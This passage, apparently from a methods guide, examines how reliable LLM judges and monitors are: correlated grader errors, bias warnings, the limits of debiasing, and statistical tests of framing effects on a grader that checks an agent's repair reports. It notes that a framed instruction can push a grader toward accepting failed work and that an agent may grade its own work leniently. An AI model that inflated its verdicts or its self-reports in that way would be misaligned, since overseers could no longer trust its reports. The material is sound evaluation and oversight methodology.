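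In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar graders could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

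Some of those errors are probably disagreements about ambiguous sentences, since people were often divided too. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent graders. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference (2.17 against 2.18), and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models' errors slightly more alike.

More accurate models don't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three averaged 92% accuracy, and their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gives the panel an effective size of 1.4 independent graders. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the correlation, because a wrong key marks every accurate grader wrong at once. A larger panel,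 which also included three Gemini models, reached an effective size of 3.8 because its weaker open models brought in more independent errors, but it was right slightly less often, at 91.5%. Effective size measures how much the errors overlap and doesn't predict accuracy.

Errors that graders share also distort comparisons between systems. Hossain and colleagues used ten open-weight graders to compare two ways of testing whether one set of answers was better than another. Counting every vote as independent evidence gave a statistically significant result in up to 28% of samples where counting each pair of answers as one observation did not. A developer who has ten graders judge 100 items therefore has 100 observations rather than 1,000.

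### More detail, warnings and second looks

A longer instruction can change which errors a grader makes without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models mark answers to 600 very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in the prompt. They compared a minimal instruction with a long one that added principles, steps and 14 worked examples. Accuracy was 96.6% with the minimal instruction and 96.0% with the long one. Their figures imply that, in some 12,000 verdicts with each instruction, the number of wrong answers marked correct fell from about 330 to 249, while the number of correct answers marked incorrect rose from about 76 to 226.

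The added text may have changed the criterion as well as the level of detail. The long instruction tells the grader to check that the reasoning is sound and to treat the whole response as false if it contains one critical error, even if the final answer looks plausible. A grader that follows it should reject some answers that match the key. The researchers also derived most of their correct labels from near-unanimous verdicts by the same graders, so a grader that disagrees with the others looks wrong.

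Developers can also warn the grader about a particular bias, or have it look for bias in its own verdict. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested both methods on seven biases, with 500 items per bias. The warning is a short passage in the instruction. In self-debiasing, the grader gives a verdict, critiques it for a named bias and then decides again, which takes three calls. The table gives accuracy on two of the biases. In the citation test, the wrong answer cited invented research.

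| Grader | Bias | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Citations | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| | Length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Citations | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| | Length | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Citations | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| | Length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

Self-debiasing improved on the standard prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations of grader and bias. The warning did better on citations. Of the 106 citation items that Opus first got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing corrected 28. In one failure, the grader's self-critique correctly labelled a paper linking vaccination to autism as fraudulent, but rated the verdict unbiased because the answer citing the paper was relevant to the question.

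The citation results probably overstate the benefit of the warning. The wrong answer was always the only one with a citation, so a grader that rejected every cited answer would have scored 100%. The warning also tells the grader not to penalise answers that sound casual or unsure, which is how the researchers had rewritten the right answers. Their tests of confident phrasing and polished formatting have the same design. These tests show that a grader can learn to discount a cue, but they don't show that it still gives weight to a genuine citation.

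A warning can also describe the wrong bias. The position warning told graders not to favour the first answer, but some graders favour the second. With that warning, Opus gave the same verdict in both orders on 85.6% of pairs, down from 87.4%. Asking Opus to look for "any systematic bias" worked about as well for position bias as naming the bias. For length bias, it raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, compared with 4.6 when the critique named the bias.

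Requiring graders and monitors to quote evidence has worked poorly as a remedy on its own. It barely reduced deference to false expert notes, and it increased false alarms in most of the monitors tested with it. It is mainly useful because a program or a person can then check that the quotation exists.

### What comparisons alone can't reveal

If a grader prefers long answers, it seems possible to estimate that preference from its verdicts and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't support this. Their model extends the logistic model for position bias:

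log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the preference for elaboration, and κ is the preference for the first position.

Suppose elaborate answer A beats terse answer B with log-odds of 1, after allowing for position. A may be better by 1 with no preference for elaboration, equally good with a preference of 1, or worse by 1 with a preference of 2. Adding any amount δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from the preference for elaboration, c, leaves every predicted verdict the same. Xu and colleagues confirmed that collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about c. The effect of position can be separated from quality because showing the same two answers in both orders changes position but not quality.

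A program meant to remove bias using only the comparisons has to make an assumption, usually that elaboration and quality are unrelated. In a test designed to make that true, five inexpensive graders found about 61% of the five best answers among 30 without the correction and 85% with it. Swapping the order of the answers left the share at 61%. Most of the leading models tested found all five best answers without any correction. On real summaries, where longer ones tended to be better, the same correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

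A developer can get the missing information in two ways. The first is to collect trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. With 40 trusted comparisons, this rule applied the correction in 59% of the cases where it would have helped and in none where it would have hurt. The second is to write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and have the grader compare them. Quality then cancels out, so the verdicts measure c directly.

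Leniency (L) in the averaging model has the same problem, because adding half a point to L and subtracting it from every item's quality leaves all the scores unchanged. Showing a grader the same work with and without a cue measures the effect of the cue, just as comparing the two versions of an answer measures c, but labels are needed to tell whether the grader is too lenient without the cue.

*DIAL* separates each grader's position bias from its preferences, extracts the ranking the graders share, and then uses a limited number of human comparisons to fit that ranking to human preferences. Ranking 20 chatbots from human comparisons alone requires estimating 19 numbers. If people's preferences follow the graders' shared ranking, *DIAL* only has to estimate one number, which sets the size of the differences between chatbots. The expected error from limited data then falls by a factor of about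 19.

If people's preferences don't follow that ranking, using it adds an error that more human labels can't reduce. To a first approximation, the shared ranking is worth using for 20 chatbots if this added error, in log loss per comparison, is below 9/n, where n is the number of human comparisons. The limit is 0.09 with 100 comparisons and 0.003 with 3,200. *DIAL* therefore has an adaptive version that lets human data revise the shared ranking. Without that revision, fitting a single number only stretches or shrinks the differences between chatbots, so a preference all the graders share, such as one for elaborate answers, stays in the ranking.

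### An instruction before and after

Suppose a company's agent has repaired a failing backup system and written a report. The first instruction below is an invented but plausible way to have it graded.

> You are a senior engineer. Our best agent wrote this report after repairing the nightly backup. A colleague has read it and is happy with it, and the customer is waiting. Please confirm that the repair worked, score the report from 1 to 5, and explain your score.

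A version that better resists framing might read:

> An agent had this task: "Find out why the nightly backup fails and fix it. Do not delete any existing backup." You have the system log, lists of the backup files from before and after the task, the agent's report, and a diagnosis that you wrote from the log before seeing the report.
>
> Label each statement MET, NOT MET or UNCLEAR.
>
> A. The report names the true cause of the failure.
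>
> B. A full backup finished without errors after the agent's last change.
>
> C. Every backup that existed before the task still exists.
>
> For each statement, quote the log lines or file entries that settle it, then give the label. The report's claims are not evidence by themselves. If the report and your diagnosis name different causes, look for evidence that decides between them. If there is none, label A UNCLEAR. Ignore length, tone and style.
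>
> Answer PASS if all three are MET, FAIL if any is NOT MET, and REFER otherwise.

The new version leaves out the waiting customer and the praise for the agent, which have no bearing on the repair. It also leaves out the colleague's opinion, which the developer can compare with the verdict afterwards. "Please confirm" presupposed success, so the new version uses statements that may be true or false. Statement C comes from the original task, which was missing from the old instruction.

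The scores on the old 1-to-5 scale had no definitions, so a grader could give a 4 to a well-written account of a failed repair. The three statements set a stricter standard, so a lower pass rate under the new version wouldn't prove that the old version caused false acceptances.

A separate, earlier call produces the diagnosis, so the report can't influence it. The diagnosis may be wrong, so a disagreement sends the grader back to the log and doesn't count as a failure by itself. The grader must quote evidence for MET as well as for NOT MET, because asking only for evidence of faults could encourage it to find faults. The quotations come before the labels so that the labels can depend on them, and a program can check that each quotation appears in the files.

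The developer still can't tell from the wording whether the grader leans toward MET. To check, the developer can run a second call with the statements reversed, such as "At least one backup that existed before the task is missing", and send conflicting answers to a person. The UNCLEAR option lets the grader avoid guessing when the log lacks the necessary information, but a grader that overuses it will pass most of its work back to people, so the developer needs to track how often it appears.

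## Testing an instruction for framing effects

An instruction can look neutral and still shift verdicts, so a team has to test it on work whose quality it already knows. In the basic test, the team runs two versions of an instruction on the same items and counts the verdicts that change. The examples below use invented numbers, and most continue with the grader that checks reports of backup repairs.

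### Collecting the items

The team first collects reports of repairs that worked and repairs that failed. Engineers or an automatic check should label each repair as a success or failure, because AI graders make too many of the same mistakes to do it.

In real work, good repairs tend to come with good explanations. If the test set has the same pattern, a grader that rates only the explanation will look as accurate as one that checks the repair. The set therefore needs failed repairs with confident, detailed explanations and successful repairs with careless ones. The simplest way to get them is to write both kinds of explanation for every repair.

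Models can produce test items easily, but people have to check them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from RAND, a research organisation, that rewrites good work to make it bad and bad work to make it good. The tool degraded 16 records of AI agents at work and improved 16. Reviewers had to edit 14 of the degraded records but only two of the improved ones.

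On those records, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 15 of the 16 improved versions correctly but only 11 of the degraded ones, while three other graders each got 14 of the degraded ones right. Opus may be too lenient, but it trails the other graders by only three records. A set this small can reveal a badly broken grader but can't measure a framing effect of a few points.

Verdicts on clear cases rarely change with the instruction, so a test set with many borderline cases needs fewer items to reveal a framing effect. Such a set also overstates the effect on live work. If a note in the instruction changes 10% of verdicts on borderline cases and no others, and a fifth of live cases are borderline, the note changes 2% of live verdicts.

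### Writing the versions

Each version should differ from the baseline in one feature. For the backup grader, the versions might be:

| Version | Change to the baseline instruction | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | None | Chance |
| Rewording | "Decide whether each statement is MET, NOT MET or UNCLEAR" | Sensitivity to wording |
| Neutral note | "A colleague has read the report and filed it in the maintenance folder" | The effect of adding any note |
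| Favourable note | "A colleague has read the report and is confident that the repair worked" | False acceptances from a hint |
| Unfavourable note | "A colleague has read the report and is confident that the repair failed" | False alarms from a hint |
| Stricter standard | "When in doubt between two labels, choose the less favourable one" | Whether the test can detect a real shift |

The three notes have the same length and opening, so comparing a hint with the neutral note isolates the effect of the colleague's opinion. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave an old and a new version of a grader the same facts about research proposals to see whether shared information would bring their scores closer together. The scores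 moved slightly closer, but irrelevant facts in the same format brought them together at least as much. Zhang and Yang report that they would have overstated three of their effects without neutral text.

Every item should get both hints, whether or not the repair worked. Brown and colleagues used only the hint that contradicted the grader's majority verdict from three runs. If a grader passes a borderline report 60% of the time, two majority verdicts, each from three runs, will differ 46% of the time even without a hint. Their design counts every such change as an effect of the hint. When every item gets both hints, chance changes go in both directions and cancel on average.

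The stricter version of the instruction checks whether the test can detect an obvious change. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a similar instruction to imitate an unannounced change in a grading service, telling the grader to pick the lower of two adjacent scores when unsure. A test that misses such an obvious change would probably miss a subtle one too.

Anyone who tests an instruction by rewording it has to check that the meaning stays the same. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, warns that paraphrases can subtly change the meaning, especially when the evaluation applies a written policy. The study avoided this problem by adding a random string of characters to the prompt instead, but no developer would make such an edit. Bellibatlu used a program to confirm that both wordings in a pair allowed the same answers and asked the question in the same direction. The wordings could still differ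 by 3.7 school grades in reading difficulty, and some put the text to be judged much earlier in the prompt than others.

A more direct check is to show the two wordings and a few borderline reports to people who don't know the purpose of the test. If they think any report deserves a different verdict under the second wording, the rewording has changed the criterion and the pair belongs in a different test.

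The team should also hold back some rewordings and hints until it has finished revising the instruction. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the revisions writes this held-back material. Otherwise the results may make the instruction look less sensitive to framing than it is. This probably happened with the guard line that Brown and colleagues wrote to resist a note they already knew. If the team revises the instruction again after seeing the held-back results, it needs new wordings for the next test.

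### Running the versions

The grader should run in the same software as in live use, since that software can affect the grader's consistency. The calls for all versions should go out in random order. Otherwise, if the provider changes the model partway through, the change will look like an effect of whichever versions ran last. The exact repeat helps catch such problems. Some verdicts will change in the repeat, but they should change about equally in both directions, so a clear net shift means something besides the instruction has changed. The repeat is also necessary because developers can't always reduce the grader's randomness. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, did not accept the temperature setting that Bellibatlu used for the other graders.

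Stored items are enough to test a grader that grades only other systems' work. An agent that reviews its own work may be more lenient toward it than stored examples suggest, so the team also has to test it on fresh output. The team can let the agent finish a task once, save the conversation, and ask for a verdict from that saved copy under each version of the instruction. If the agent redid the task for each version, its work would differ each time, and the verdicts couldn't be compared item by item. Someone also has to label the new work.

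### Counting the changed verdicts

Suppose the team compares the favourable note with the neutral note on 312 reports of failed repairs.

| | Passed with favourable note | Not passed with favourable note |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with neutral note | 40 | 8 |
| Not passed with neutral note | 24 | 240 |

The favourable note raises false acceptances from 48 to 64, or by 5.1 percentage points. (The backup grader can also answer REFER, which counts here as not passing.) To judge whether chance could explain this, McNemar's test looks only at the 32 reports whose verdicts changed. If the note had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

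z = (c − b) / √(b + c) = (24 − 8) / √32 = 2.83

A value this far from zero would arise by chance about once in 200 tests. If the team had ignored the pairing and compared 48 out of 312 with 64 out of 312 as though they came from different reports, the probability would have been about 1 in 10. Pairing helps because most of the variation comes from differences between reports, which are the same under both versions.

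The formula is an approximation. An exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, but Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too cautious. Its false positive rate was barely above 3% instead of the intended 5%, even with 100 pairs. A test this cautious also misses more real effects. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided probability. Its false positive rate did not exceed 5% in any of 9,595 scenarios.

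The choice between the exact test and the mid-p test can determine whether a close result counts as significant. In one reanalysed medical study, 16 patients changed in one direction after treatment and 6 in the other. The exact test gives p = 0.053 and the mid-p test gives p = 0.035, so only the mid-p result is below the usual 0.05 cut-off.

The team should run the test separately on failed and successful repairs, because it needs both results to distinguish a change of operating point from a loss of discrimination.

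Comparing several versions of the instruction on two groups of reports involves many tests, and at the usual cut-off of 0.05, about one in 20 will look significant by chance even if the wording has no effect. Holm's correction makes the cut-off stricter. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a result fails.

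McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. They aren't if the team wrote several explanations for each repair, because a grader that misjudges a repair once will probably misjudge it again. The team can instead use a confidence interval clustered by repair. A program draws repairs at random with replacement, keeps all the verdicts on each drawn repair together, recalculates the shift, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

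Clustering can greatly reduce the information in a test. Suppose 312 verdicts come from 78 repairs with four explanations each, and the changes within a repair have a correlation of 0.5. The data then contain as much information as 312 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 125, independent verdicts. The items themselves can also be clustered if they share a source. Bellibatlu's 250 summaries came from only 92 articles, so Bellibatlu recalculated the intervals by source, and the conclusions did not change.

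### How many items a test needs

The number of items depends on how large a shift the team wants to detect and how many verdicts change in total. Changes that cancel out add noise, so a shift of 5 points is harder to detect when 20% of verdicts change than when 10% do. Connor's formula of 1987, as given in *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, is

n = [1.96 √p + 0.84 √(p − δ²)]² / δ²

Here p is the share of verdicts that change in either direction, and δ is the net shift. The constant 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test will detect a real shift of size δ four times out of five. With p = 0.10 and δ = 0.05,

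n = [1.96 × 0.316 + 0.84 × 0.312]² / 0.0025 = 312

*The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* gives an alternative formula by Miettinen, which yields 290. According to the documentation for the statistics program SAS, this formula is usually slightly more accurate but can underestimate the number, so 312 is the safer figure.

| Verdicts that change | Net shift | Items needed to detect the shift | Items needed to rule it out |
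|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 155 | 172 |
| 10% | 5 points | 312 | 343 |
| 20% | 5 points | 626 | 686 |
| 10% | 2 points | 1,960 | 2,141 |
| 10% | 1 point | 7,847 | 8,564 |

It is reasonable to assume that a light rewording will change 10% of verdicts. In *Jagged Judges*, rerunning a prompt, adding a random string or swapping two arguments changed an average of 2% to 9% of verdicts from nine leading models, on items chosen to be difficult. A confident hint can change many more, so a pilot run on about 100 items is a better guide than any published figure.

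The 312 items must all be failed repairs if the team is measuring false acceptances, and all successful repairs if it is measuring false alarms. Detecting a 5-point rise in each therefore takes 624 items, and running the baseline and the six other versions on all of them takes 4,368 calls.

### No effect found, or a small effect shown

Suppose the team tests a rewording on the 312 failed repairs, and 17 verdicts change from fail to pass while 14 change from pass to fail. The net shift is 1 percentage point, which is far from statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from −2.5 to +4.5 points, so this result doesn't rule out an effect.

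To show that an effect is small, the team has to choose a limit in advance and use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a shift that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, they do if the whole 90% interval lies inside the limits. Here that interval runs from −2.0 to +3.9 points, so the team has shown that the shift is smaller than 5 points but not that it is smaller than 2. The last column of the table gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing this test when the true shift is zero.

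Researchers have to set the limit before they have the data. Zhang and Yang calculated the smallest limit their results could satisfy, and they acknowledge that such a figure shows only which effects the data exclude. It doesn't show that the remaining effects are too small to matter.

Bellibatlu instead treats a result as uninformative if the measured effect is smaller than the test could reliably detect, which was true of 36 of the 87 readable combinations of grader and task. This rule helps prevent small numbers from being read as proof of stability, but it can be too pessimistic. It would class the rewording's 1-point shift as uninformative because the test could reliably detect only shifts of at least 5 points, yet the interval excludes any shift above 3.9 points.

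### Setting the limit from consequences

The limit on how much a new wording may shift results should depend on the consequences of the shift. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 actions a day, nearly all of them acceptable. If a new wording raises its false alarm rate from 1% to 2%, people have about 1,000 more flags to review every day. At five minutes each, that takes about 83 hours, a full day's work for ten people.

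A team that can tolerate an extra daily cost C from each kind of error can work out two limits:

- limit on false alarms = C / (acceptable actions per day × cost of one review)
- limit on missed bad actions = C / (bad actions per day × cost of one miss)

Suppose C is $500, a review costs $5, ten actions a day are bad, and a miss costs $1,000. The false alarm rate can then rise by at most 500 / (100,000 × 5), or 0.1 percentage points. The miss rate can rise by at most 500 / (10 × 1,000), or 5 points. A single limit of 2 points for both would be needlessly strict about misses and allow $10,000 a day in extra reviews.

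The two limits also need different test sets. If 10% of verdicts on bad actions change, ruling out a 5-point rise takes 343 bad actions, which the team may have to construct. Ruling out a 0.1-point rise in false alarms takes about 86,000 acceptable actions, even if only 1% of verdicts change, but that is less than a day's traffic. The test depends on the changed verdicts, so reviewers need to label only the 860 or so actions that one version flagged and the other didn't. Detecting the jump in false alarms from 1% to 2% takes only about 1,200 acceptable actions if 1.5% of verdicts change.

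### Testing again when the grader changes

A test result applies only to the instruction and grader tested. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared the verdicts of four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of the MiniMax model on the same items. They made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, using McNemar's test with Holm's correction. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next significantly improved accuracy, and it did so on two of the three sets of paired answers.

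A team still needs to check before swapping one MiniMax release for the next, because two graders can be equally accurate and wrong about different items. One of the sets had 419 pairs, which is too few to detect a shift much smaller than 4 points if 10% of verdicts change. Biases also persisted through the updates. The newest release, M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, the highest rate of the four MiniMax releases.

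Zhang and Yang found a more drastic failure when Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a grader of research proposals. Version 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, yet it still wrote specific comments on each one. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Paraphrasing the instruction restored part of the spread in its scores but made no difference to version 3.1. Testing the two wordings on version 3.1 would therefore not have shown that the choice mattered for version 3.2. The failure was also specific to the task, since version 3.2 could still tell good work from bad in code review.

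Under one proposal, a team tests a new grader with about 200 calls on a fixed set of labelled items before using it. The team does not use the new grader if more than half its scores are identical or if it barely separates sound work from flawed work. If its ranking of the items differs from the old grader's by more than reruns would explain, the team rescores past work or keeps the old grader. If only the general level of the scores has moved, the team adjusts the pass mark.

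Such a small check is better at detecting a problem than at measuring it. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of the 48 check items crossed the cut-off, compared with 33% of a larger set. With Google's Gemma, the check instead overestimated the change. Zhang and Yang also set their thresholds after seeing most of their data. A team can use the quick check to decide whether to run the full set of versions on a new grader.

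Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. The team should use a dated version where one is available. Rerunning the baseline on the same labelled items every week or so will reveal most other changes.

### What to report

Readers can judge a claim that an instruction resists framing only if the report includes:

- the grader's exact version and settings, the software around it and the dates of the test
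- the full text of every version, including those the team tried and dropped
- the number of items of each kind, who labelled them, and how common borderline cases are compared with live work
- the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, for right and wrong work separately, with clustered intervals and the same counts for the exact repeat
- the limits, the reasons for them and when the team set them
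- the number of refusals and unreadable replies, and how the software treated them

Readers need the counts in each direction to repeat McNemar's test, because two pass rates alone aren't enough. The last item spoiled one of the experiments by Yang and colleagues. They had pairs of graders debate their verdicts, and a weak grader's accuracy rose by as much as 32 points when it debated a strong one. Their software recorded every unreadable first answer as a vote for answer A and didn't save the replies, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from answers that became readable in later rounds.
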